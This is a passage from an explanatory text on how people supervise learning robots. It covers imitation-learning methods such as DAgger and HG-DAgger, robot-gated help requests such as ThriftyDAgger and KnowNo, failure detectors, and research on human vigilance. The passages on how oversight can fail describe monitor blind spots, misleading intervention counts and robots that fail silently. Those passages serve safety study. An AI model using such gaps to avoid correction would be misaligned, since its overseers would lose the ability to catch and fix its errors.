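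The third row of the table below applies the formula to the previous section's invented household robot, which starts one dangerous event per 1,000 hours.

| Learner | Time between dangerous attempts | Watching needed for 120 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained program | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, program that already avoids the zone | 22 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| Household robot (invented figures) | 1,000 hours | 120,000 hours, or about 70 working years |

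A modern vision system that has already trained on millions of images might need far fewer than 120 examples. But even ten examples would take 10,000 hours, and that covers only one kind of danger. The formula also assumes that the supervisor labels every example correctly.

The human's work therefore increases as the robot gets safer. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program which learns faster can add to this work, because it soon stops making the mistakes needed to train the blocker. They suggest seeking out catastrophes, for instance by first training a program in simulation to look for them. This could work well for a robot arm and a table, but it is less promising for dangers that involve people, whose reactions are hard to simulate. They also suggest letting the person rest while the robot is far from danger, which would require software that can reliably tell when to call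 them back.

### Why copying demonstrations fails

A supervisor who corrects a robot's action, instead of only vetoing it, shows the robot what to do as well as what it did wrong. The simplest way to teach by example is to record an expert doing the task and train a policy to choose the same action in the same situation. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning.

Cloning gives a policy few examples of recovery, because the expert rarely gets into difficulty. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to return from the edge. When the policy makes a small mistake, it drifts into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

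Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to a mistake at every later step. An early mistake can therefore spoil nearly T steps, and there are T chances to make one, so the total cost can grow with T²:

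J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total expected cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. At five decisions per second, a one-minute task has 300 steps. If ε is 0.001 and each mistake is isolated, the policy makes 0.3 mistakes per minute on average. If mistakes compound, the upper bound on the extra cost is 90. Most tasks won't be that bad, but in some examples the cost does grow with the square of T.

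Ross and colleagues' answer was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a policy on the recordings. They then run this policy, perhaps with the expert's choices mixed in at random, and record the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that performs best in validation. The expert's advice so covers the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

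With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a much better bound:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 1 and ε_N is 0.001, the extra cost over 300 steps is 0.3 plus the constant. In practice ε_N may be higher than ε, because the robot gets into more varied situations than the expert does.

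The proof assumes that the expert can label every situation the robot reaches, and that the training error is strongly convex, a mathematical property that generally doesn't hold for neural networks. Its simplest form also assumes unlimited data in each round. With limited data, the result holds only with high probability and needs more rounds.

For safety, u matters most. A robot that steers slightly off course can recover in a few steps, so u is small. If a robot drops hot soup on somebody, no expert can undo the harm. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the bound is no better than the one for copying. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible accidents, the ones a supervisor most needs to prevent. The guarantee also does not limit the harm done during training, when a half-trained policy is choosing the actions.

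Ross and colleagues' experiments show the benefit. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer on a track the kart could fall off. More demonstration laps did not improve the copying policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the copying policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

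### Letting the person take the wheel

DAgger is awkward for a human expert. If the policy has full control, the person has to say what they would do without feeling the result. If control switches between them at random, the person may feel that the steering lags and start to overcorrect. Either way, an unfinished policy is driving at least part of the time.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the decision to the person. "HG" stands for human-gated. The policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and hands control back when ready. In symbols:

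action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

where g is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. The system records the person's actions as training data only while g is 1, so all the new examples show how to recover from trouble. This should give better data than DAgger, because the person is really driving. But DAgger's proof needs a label for every situation the policy visits, and HG-DAgger has none for the situations in which the person did nothing, so the proof does not carry over directly.

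Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Every method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or copying. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more often. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag had made the human's labels less accurate.

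Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the copying policy collided once and left the road six times. This is weak evidence because the test used only five obstacle layouts, and the researchers present it only as a reason for further testing.

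Two people oversaw the real car. One taught the policy using an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched the car throughout. Because different people did the teaching and the guarding, the results do not show that one person can do both. The researchers also warn that the method is unsuitable where a human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react. By the calculations in the previous section, this would exclude many fast movements of a robot arm.

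The timing of the takeovers was also useful. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and used how much their outputs differed as a measure of uncertainty. They set a threshold from the level of uncertainty at the moments when the person took over. The finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as when it started from situations below it. A person's interventions can therefore help to map where a policy is unreliable, which might later guide a robot in deciding when to call for help.

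### Approving the robot's suggestions

The supervisor can also act before the robot does. This is the idea behind SPARC ("supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies"). Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested SPARC in two English primary schools (*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, 2019).

The robot starts with no policy, and the supervisor chooses everything it does. It learns from these choices and soon begins to propose actions on a tablet. The supervisor can accept a proposal, reject it or choose a different action. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay. The robot is meant to take control gradually as its proposals improve and need less correction.

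In the study, children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about food webs with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They had to keep ten animals alive by working out what each one ate. The robot could encourage the child, repeat a rule, draw attention to something or move an animal towards its food. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animals and objects, and chose between them using 210 measurements of the game and the interaction.

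The software had a lot to learn from a few hours of teaching, so when the supervisor chose an action, she also marked on the tablet which parts of the game had led her to choose it. The software stored the action with those details and a positive or negative score, then looked for similar stored cases when proposing its next action.

Senft and colleagues divided 75 children into three equal groups. The first had a passive robot that gave instructions but no help during the game. The second had the supervised robot, which kept learning from one child to the next. The third had an autonomous robot that used the policy the supervisor had taught. One psychology PhD student, who did not know the hypotheses, taught the robot in all 25 supervised sessions.

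The autonomous robot reproduced the timing of the supervisor's actions well, although it used some of them more or less often than she had. Children with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more correct links between animals and food during the game than children with the passive robot did. But the analysis found no meaningful difference in how much the groups' test scores improved. Children with the passive robot gained an average of 12% of the knowledge they had been missing, compared with 11% for the supervised robot and 14% for the autonomous one. The study is good evidence that a robot can quickly learn a supervisor's way of helping, but it doesn't show that the help taught the children more.

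It also doesn't show that the supervisor's job shrank. The numbers of accepted proposals, rejected proposals and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions, although the researchers had expected her to accept more proposals and make fewer corrections as the robot learned.

Her diary gives a more complicated picture. In the first three sessions she mostly dismissed the proposals so that nothing inappropriate would get through. From about the twelfth session she let the robot do more and reported that the work had become easier. At the start of some later sessions she even typed notes on a laptop while keeping an eye on the tablet. But she never trusted the robot completely, and wrote, "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even when they were valid. Senft and colleagues attribute the constant workload mainly to the robot making proposals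 too often for her to consider each one properly. Another supervisor might have behaved differently.

The delay rule saves effort, but if the supervisor looks away at the wrong moment, the robot carries out its proposal as if she had agreed. In a game about food webs, the result is an unhelpful remark. A robot holding a knife should probably wait for explicit approval, even though this would slow it down and give the supervisor more to do.

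In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, an earlier account of the same project, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues report that the teaching took about an hour and a half, while the 2019 paper reports a little over three hours. Either is a very short time for teaching a robot. Senft and colleagues note that collecting a million examples from a person at one per second would take more than 250 hours. They also acknowledge that the supervisor made a few mistakes. She could delete a mistaken example from the robot's memory, but the researchers had not given the robot any way to put things right with the child.

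### Corrections on real robots in 2025 and 2026

Taking over a car is fairly simple because the driver can grab the wheel, but taking over a robot with two arms is harder. If the operator's controls are in a different position from the robot's arms at the moment of takeover, the arms may jerk to match the controls.

*RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair of motorised control arms that copy the robot's movements while it works by itself, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes hold of them. The arms also pass some of the force on the robot back to the operator. In training, which follows HG-DAgger, the operator gives a few complete demonstrations, the policy tries the task, and the operator steps in when it fails.

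The researchers compared this with copying on three tasks, using the same number of recorded runs for both methods. In each case, the table shows the result with the most data, after they retrained the policy from scratch on everything collected.

| Task | Recorded runs | Success with copying | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting metal bars in a bin | 36 | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Carrying a bar to a distant bin | 20 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
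| Four-step task in a toy kitchen | 45 | 0% | 30% |

The advantage is consistent, but the tests were small. The first task had 18 test positions, so the gain was two extra successes. In the toy kitchen, the robot had to open a cupboard, pick up a tomato, put it in a pot and turn the right dial. Corrections helped most with the last step. But even the corrected policy failed to finish the task in 70% of attempts, so it would still need somebody nearby.

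Corrections also reduced the time the operator spent controlling the robot. In the kitchen task, copying required a person to control the robot for all 25,694 recorded steps. With corrections, they controlled it for 52% of 20,844 steps, or about 10,800. The operator still had to watch the other 10,000 or so to know when to intervene. Wu and colleagues measure effort in steps, not hours, so total working time could have fallen much less than time spent controlling the robot. They also say the system needs a skilled operator to oversee the robot continually, which could limit its use.

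Success rates have since risen. *BEE* (2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and improves it through reinforcement learning with human corrections. It treats some parts of a correction as more reliable than others. If people always adjust the gripper's height in the same way but vary its sideways path, the method keeps the policy close to the corrections on height and gives it more freedom sideways. Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE reached an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods with the same amount of new data. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real tasks. This is a strong result for precise work, but the robot still fails about one attempt in eleven.

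Humanoids are harder to correct because the operator has to manage a whole body and two hands with many joints. *ROVE* (2026) reports that human interventions on humanoids are often poor examples, and that robots that copy them can learn hesitant, inefficient or wrong movements. Its method learns to estimate how much progress each part of a recording made towards the goal, then trains the policy to favour the better parts. On difficult manipulation tasks, it outperformed the methods it was compared with and kept improving over several rounds of correction. Some corrections from the remote operators at 1X and Tau Robotics may also be poor examples.

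Better learning methods have not generally removed the need to watch. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews earlier systems of this kind and finds that the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. It proposes a learned "intervention agent" to do these jobs, with human takeover as a backstop.

### Blind spots and falling intervention counts

A robot that learns from a supervisor is also affected by what the supervisor misses. The blocker scheme labels every action the person lets through as "safe", including any dangerous ones they did not notice. In HG-DAgger, a danger the person overlooks produces no correction for the policy to learn from. Some methods penalize the robot when an intervention starts. If the person misses the danger, the robot receives no penalty and may become more likely to repeat the action.

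More training with the same supervisor is unlikely to fix this. DAgger's bound compares the robot with the expert, so it allows a robot to be as unsafe as the person who taught it. Suppose a technician doesn't know that a cleaning product gives off toxic fumes when mixed with bleach. The technician will let the robot mix them every time, and the data will contain no record of a mistake. A second supervisor with different knowledge, or somebody who checks the recordings later, has a better chance of catching it.

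Blind spots also make it hard to measure progress. Companies and researchers often take a falling number of interventions as a sign that a robot is improving, and Wu and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to stop collecting data. But the number depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Leaving aside unnecessary interventions:

interventions per hour = errors per hour × share of errors the supervisor catches

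Suppose a robot makes 10 serious errors an hour and its supervisor catches 90% of them. The log shows 9 interventions an hour, and 1 error gets through. A month later, the log shows 4.5 interventions an hour. If the robot now makes only 5 errors an hour and the supervisor still catches 90%, 0.5 errors an hour get through. If the robot still makes 10 errors and the supervisor now catches only 45%, 5.5 get through, eleven times as many. The log looks the same in both cases. The second case is quite possible, because people tend to pay less attention to a machine that seldom seems to need intervention.

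A supervisor might also step in less often because their employer wants them to. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished. If a company rewards technicians for intervening less, the number of interventions may fall even if the robot hasn't improved.

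In the SPARC study, the number of interventions may also understate how much the robot improved, because the supervisor kept rejecting proposals that she considered valid.

When a supervisor intervenes less often, the robot may have become safer or the supervisor may have stopped looking. To tell which, a company needs a measure that does not depend on the supervisor. Kelly and colleagues ran their finished policies without human corrections and counted collisions and departures from the road. A company can do the same in a test kitchen where a failure hurts nobody. For a robot already at work, the company can ask a second person to review a random sample of recordings, including hours when nobody intervened, and count the errors the supervisor missed, though this takes more human time.

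## Can the robot know when to call for help?

Robot-gated supervision, in which the software decides when to call, frees the supervisor to do other work. But the supervisor then hears only about trouble the software has detected.

In the chain of probabilities that leads to a prevented accident, the robot's chance of calling replaces the person's chance of noticing:

P(prevented) = P(robot calls in time) × P(supervisor deals with the call)

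The hypothetical household supervisor who watched constantly prevented harm in about 76% of dangerous events. A supervisor who handles 95% of calls successfully would match that only if the robot called in 80% of dangerous events. A more alert or better-trained supervisor can handle more calls successfully, but cannot help when the robot fails to call.

### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget

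*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combined two warning signs that a robot can compute about itself. In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Newer detectors still build on similar signals.

A person first demonstrated the task 30 times. The researchers then trained five copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The copies output similar movements in familiar situations, but their outputs tend to differ in unfamiliar ones because the training data has no examples to imitate. The researchers call the variance of these outputs "novelty".

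Novelty alone misses situations that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder. A further network therefore estimates Q, the chance that the robot will finish the task if it takes action a in state s. (Strictly, Q gives slightly less weight to success that comes later.) Risk is what remains:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The robot calls if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing a budget for how often the robot may call. With a budget of 1%, the software sets each threshold so that 1% of all the states the robot has visited exceed it. In the ring test, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

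The rule for handing control back is stricter. The robot resumes only when its proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This keeps control from flipping back and forth. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as:

burden = number of calls × (time to switch over + time spent helping)

When switching takes a long time, one long intervention burdens the supervisor less than several short ones. After each attempt, the software retrains the policy on the supervisor's corrections, much as DAgger does, and recalculates the thresholds.

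A budget describes how much help is available, which may differ from how much the robot needs. An excellent robot will still call for help in its worst 1% of moments. If a robot is often in trouble, the recalculated thresholds rise until the same trouble counts as ordinary. "Risk" here means only the risk of not finishing the task, so a robot that burns somebody with soup on its way to the table could have a low risk score throughout.

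Both signals helped in the ring test. The trained robot succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot trained with human-gated HG-DAgger. When it could call a person, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. With a person still on call, it succeeded in 12 of 20 without the novelty signal and 18 of 20 without the risk signal. A real surgical robot using the full method to thread a cable around pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

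Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. In the robot-gated conditions, participants played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and didn't play the game. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, calls for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for handing control back to the robot.

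| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

*Averages over ten participants.*

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks and participants found 58% more pairs in the game than with LazyDAgger. Participants also reported less mental demand and frustration with these two methods than with the other two. A robot can also call for help too often. With SafeDAgger, participants were interrupted 22 times and made little progress in the game, and the robots completed the fewest tasks.

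These are good results for productivity, but they provide little evidence about preventing accidents. While a person had control, the simulation paused until they pressed a key, so a slow response did no damage. Participants also had less free time than "on call" suggests. Even with ThriftyDAgger, they spent about 365 of 626 seconds (58% of the session) controlling a robot.

### Predicting when the supervisor would step in

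Disagreement among copies of a policy is only an indirect sign that a person would want to intervene. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows two mismatches in a driving simulator. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert judged that the learner needed help, but the disagreement measure did not trigger a call. In the other, a more experienced learner was taking a bend correctly, but the measure triggered a call.

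The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is designed to predict directly whether the supervisor would intervene. The supervisor watches the first two runs and corrects the robot. A network then learns to score the supervisor's actions −1, and the robot's own proposals +1 when they differ noticeably from the supervisor's. A high score means the supervisor would probably step in.

Training also passes part of each score back to the states that came before it, so the robot can call before it makes the mistake. Without this step, the success rate fell from 82% to 57%. As the robot's choices come to match the expert's, the scores fall and the robot calls less often. Someone still has to choose AIM's initial threshold, which the researchers set at the highest 5% of scores.

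Each method received 2,000 steps of the expert's time, and the learners were then tested alone on unfamiliar roads. AIM reached its destination in 82% of drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself. In a simple four-room maze, AIM succeeded 63% of the time with only about 400 steps of expert help, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42% of the time.

HG-DAgger reached 61% in the driving test, but that comparison is less fair to the older method because its learner had only 2,000 steps of practice, while AIM's had about 7,700. HG-DAgger's expert had to watch every step. The comparison still shows how much more practice a robot can get from the same amount of supervision when nobody has to watch the uneventful parts.

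The expert in these experiments was a neural network trained for 20 million steps, and no human took part. The network answered immediately and followed a consistent rule. Cai, Peng and Zhou acknowledge that real demonstrations may be faulty. A tired technician who corrects a mistake one day and ignores it the next would give AIM a much less predictable pattern to learn.

### A guarantee from conformal prediction

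Neither ThriftyDAgger nor AIM comes with a proof that the robot will call for help often enough. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this kind for KnowNo, their system for a robot that uses a language model to choose its next step.

Given an instruction and a list of objects in view, the language model proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each. These confidences are unreliable on their own, because choices given 90% confidence can be wrong far more than 10% of the time.

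Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning unreliable confidences into a reliable set of plausible answers. It starts with calibration. The researchers collect N example situations of the kind that the robot will face and label the correct option in each. They used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks. Each example gets a score:

score = 1 − (model's confidence in the correct option)

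A high score means the model gave the correct option little credit. The researchers sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose an error allowance ε. The threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and an allowance of 15%:

k = 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.80. In any new situation, the robot then keeps every option to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.20. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

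For example, somebody tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.20, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only one option remains and the robot goes ahead.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401 scores. The score therefore has a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of being no higher than the threshold. When it is no higher, the set contains the correct option. The robot then carries out that option if it is the only one in the set, or otherwise offers the set to a person, who picks the correct one.

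This argument holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A worse model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options on the list regardless of content, 87% of plans were still correct, but the cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new situations. In the worst 1% of draws of 400 examples, the robot's true rate would be about 81% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold so that the 85% holds for 99% of calibration sets. By their formula, this means using roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

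The proof also extends to tasks with several steps. If each step had an independent 85% chance of being right, a three-step task would succeed only 61% of the time. KnowNo avoids this by scoring each example task by its worst step, the one where the model assigned the lowest confidence to the correct option. The 85% then applies to the whole task. Another version handles requests with more than one acceptable answer, such as "bring me a soda" when there are two kinds on the table.

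### What the 85% leaves out

In an office kitchen, a real robot had a target of choosing the right plan 85% of the time. It chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help, and asked for help in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The proof covers the choice of plan and assumes that the list of objects is right and that the robot's movements succeed.

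The guarantee also holds only on average, not for any single request or type of request. Suppose one request in ten is dangerous. A robot that is right on 93% of the ordinary requests and only 13% of the dangerous ones still averages 85%. This is probably the most important limitation for a household robot, since a calibration set drawn from everyday chores will contain few dangerous requests. A company could calibrate on dangerous requests separately, but it would first have to collect several hundred of them.

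If the surroundings change, a new score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the proof doesn't apply. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a family's home. Retraining the language model also voids the guarantee, so a robot that keeps learning needs regular recalibration.

Finally, the person has to answer correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person gets 5% of the answers wrong, the success rate can fall by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues list human error, along with errors in perception and movement, as future work.

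Later research has also applied conformal prediction to movement. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes FIPER, a 2025 detector that checks whether a robot's situation is unfamiliar and its planned movements uncertain. FIPER calibrates both checks on successful runs. This can limit how often it interrupts similar successful runs, but without failures in the calibration data, it cannot establish what share of failures it will catch.

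How often a robot asks for help varies widely with the task. In simulation, KnowNo asked in 18% of cases when the instructions used unusual names for objects, and in 79% when they left the number of objects vague. On a real table of toy food, where the robot had to guess a person's tastes, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made these instructions ambiguous on purpose, so the robot might ask less often in an ordinary household. Still, a supervisor who had to answer questions in nine tasks out of ten would have little time for other work.

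### When nobody answers

CoBot, a wheeled robot that ran errands in office buildings at Carnegie Mellon University, had no supervisor on duty. It had no arms to press lift buttons, so it asked people nearby to press them. CoBot could easily recognise when it needed help, because it needed help with every lift, but it got that help only if somebody was there and willing to stop.

Suppose people pass the lift at random, one every ten minutes on average, and half of them agree to help. The robot will wait 20 minutes on average, and has a 5% chance of still waiting after an hour. At night it may wait until morning.

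This only delayed CoBot, because a robot standing next to a lift is already in a safe state. A robot holding a pan of hot oil would need to put the pan down and turn off the hob before asking for help, or at least be able to do so if nobody replied. Unlike the teaching robot in the English primary schools, it should also treat silence as a refusal.

A passer-by may also give a wrong answer. Somebody who has never seen the robot may not know which of two bowls is microwave-safe, and is not responsible for the result. A company that relies on a proof like Ren and colleagues' should therefore count unanswered calls and wrong answers in its own tests.

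### Detecting failure in large robot models

Vision-language-action models produce movements directly and don't usually offer a list of options, so researchers have to look for signs of trouble in the movements or inside the model.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such signs. The first is how far the model's internal features differ from those in its training data. The second is a mismatch between successive plans. The model plans a short sequence of movements and makes a new plan before finishing the old one, so the two overlap. If they differ where they overlap, the model may be in difficulty. The method needs no examples of failure and adds little computation.

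Other monitors use a second large model to watch the robot, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead uses small, simple programs to read the robot model's internal activity. On simulated and real tasks with π0.5, an openly available robot model, these programs detected failures about as well as a second model, or better.

Detecting failure is useful only if there is still time to act. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving a simulated robot's state at regular points during each attempt, then restarting it from those points more than 128,000 times. After each restart, the robot either carried on or first performed a fixed recovery movement, such as letting go of the object and backing away.

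In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 reached a saved point from which carrying on was likely to succeed. When the recovery movement was also an option, the number rose to 34. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that raised the alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while detected 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average, and many would have been too late for either response to work.

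A skilled person might have rescued some of the attempts that the fixed movement could not. But if the alarm comes late, the soup may already have spilled, even if the supervisor responds perfectly. A company that tests a detector should therefore record how much time each alarm leaves to intervene, as well as how many failures the detector catches.

### What false alarms cost

A robot that calls at the slightest doubt will miss few failures, but it will also waste the supervisor's time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when calling so readily stops being worthwhile, for an alarm that ends the attempt and restarts the task.

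One analysis measures losses in resets and assumes that a typical successful attempt takes time equivalent to a tenth of a reset. In one of its test sets, about 137 of every 1,000 attempts would fail, each wasting time equivalent to 0.23 resets before it ran out of time. A detector that stopped all 137 at the very start would save the equivalent of about 31 resets. Each false alarm would lose the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because it adds a reset and throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. The saving would therefore be cancelled by 25 false alarms among the 863 good attempts, a rate of 2.9%.

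Across the two robot models tested, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. The real detectors did not come usefully close to it. The monitor that watched for a stalled arm had a limit of only 1% because it reacted late, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Another detector, which used the robot model's internal features, had a target of 5% but reached 26.5% on tasks it had not seen. In the two main test sets, no real detector was clearly better than letting every attempt run to the end.

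This result depends heavily on how serious a failure is. Every failure in the experiment was a simulated attempt that ran out of time, so nobody could get hurt. If one failure in a thousand scalded a child, a company should accept far more false alarms than this calculation allows. A quick question to a supervisor may also take much less work than a full reset. The result is a good reason to check a detector's false alarms on new tasks, but it does little to justify running a robot near people without a detector.

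When danger is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a robot checks itself at 100,000 moments, 100 of them dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will make 90 justified calls and 999 unnecessary ones. The supervisor will find a real problem in about one call out of twelve, and may come to expect nothing serious when the robot calls.

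### Confident mistakes

The supervisor at least learns about a false alarm. When a robot makes a mistake with confidence, it does not call at all.

Each method in this section can fail to call for help when the robot is confidently wrong. ThriftyDAgger's five copies learn from the same demonstrations, so they can all agree on the same wrong movement. If no demonstration showed them that a plastic bowl melts on a hot hob, they may all propose putting it there. *VLA-FAIL* can miss a robot that confidently stops working or ignores its instructions, because the robot's plans remain consistent. The paper warns against relying on the detector alone for safety around people.

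KnowNo's 15% allowance covers two kinds of error. Sometimes several options remain and none is correct, in which case the person sees the list and can halt the robot. Sometimes only one option remains and it is wrong, and the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee limits only the total, so in principle all 15% could be errors of the second kind.

Learning from calls may not correct these mistakes, because the robot receives no correction when it doesn't call. ThriftyDAgger can use failed attempts to improve its risk estimate, but only if the software detects that they failed. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes a cup. Every movement may succeed and the cup may still be dirty, so the robot needs a separate test for cleanliness. Without one, it would record a success and have no reason to call next time.

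To find out how often a robot fails silently, a company could have a person watch every minute of a trial and count the failures the robot did not report. To show that it reports at least nine in ten failures, the robot would have to report 29 in a row, the same number of successes needed in the operators' alarm drills. If the robot fails once a day, that would take about a month of continuous watching, and the company would have to start again after any update that changes how the robot behaves.

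## How well do people watch a machine that seldom fails?

If a robot fails without calling for help, only somebody who is already watching can step in. That person may watch for weeks without seeing anything dangerous. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. Their findings help explain a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 and suggest how much a company can expect of the people who watch its robots.

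### The first half-hour

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its radar operators could work efficiently, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. Participants watched a pointer move around a large dial in small jumps, about one per second, and had to press a button whenever it made a double jump. This happened 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals. A session typically lasted two hours.

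People watching for rare signals lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour. This decline in detection as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. The air force sharply cut its operators' shifts as a result.

Mackworth's participants still caught most of the double jumps, so the decrement does not by itself make a supervisor useless. But the jumps came every two and a half minutes on average. The hypothetical household robot starts a dangerous event once in 1,000 hours, which is 24,000 times less often.

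In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that plant designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Citing Mackworth, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The operator also gets out of practice, although the situations that require a takeover tend to be difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training. A full-time supervisor of the household robot would meet about two dangerous events a year, far too few to learn from.

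### Losing track of the process

A person who stops running a process also knows less about its current state. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system gave people different amounts of help with their decisions. When the system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness than those who had given it up completely. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working out answers to passively receiving them.

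People may also stop checking a machine because it has always been right. Psychologists call this automation complacency. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it affected experts as well as beginners and that simple practice did not eliminate it. It appeared mainly when other tasks competed for the person's attention. Someone who only monitors one machine may therefore do considerably better than someone who also drives a second robot, as AutoRT's supervisors sometimes did.

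After the Arizona crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed this research. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, and concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. That conclusion is a little too sweeping, because the result depends so much on what else the person has to do.

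### Missing what rarely appears

People miss some things more because they are rare than because the person watching is tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how often it appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Researchers have since found the same effect in radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

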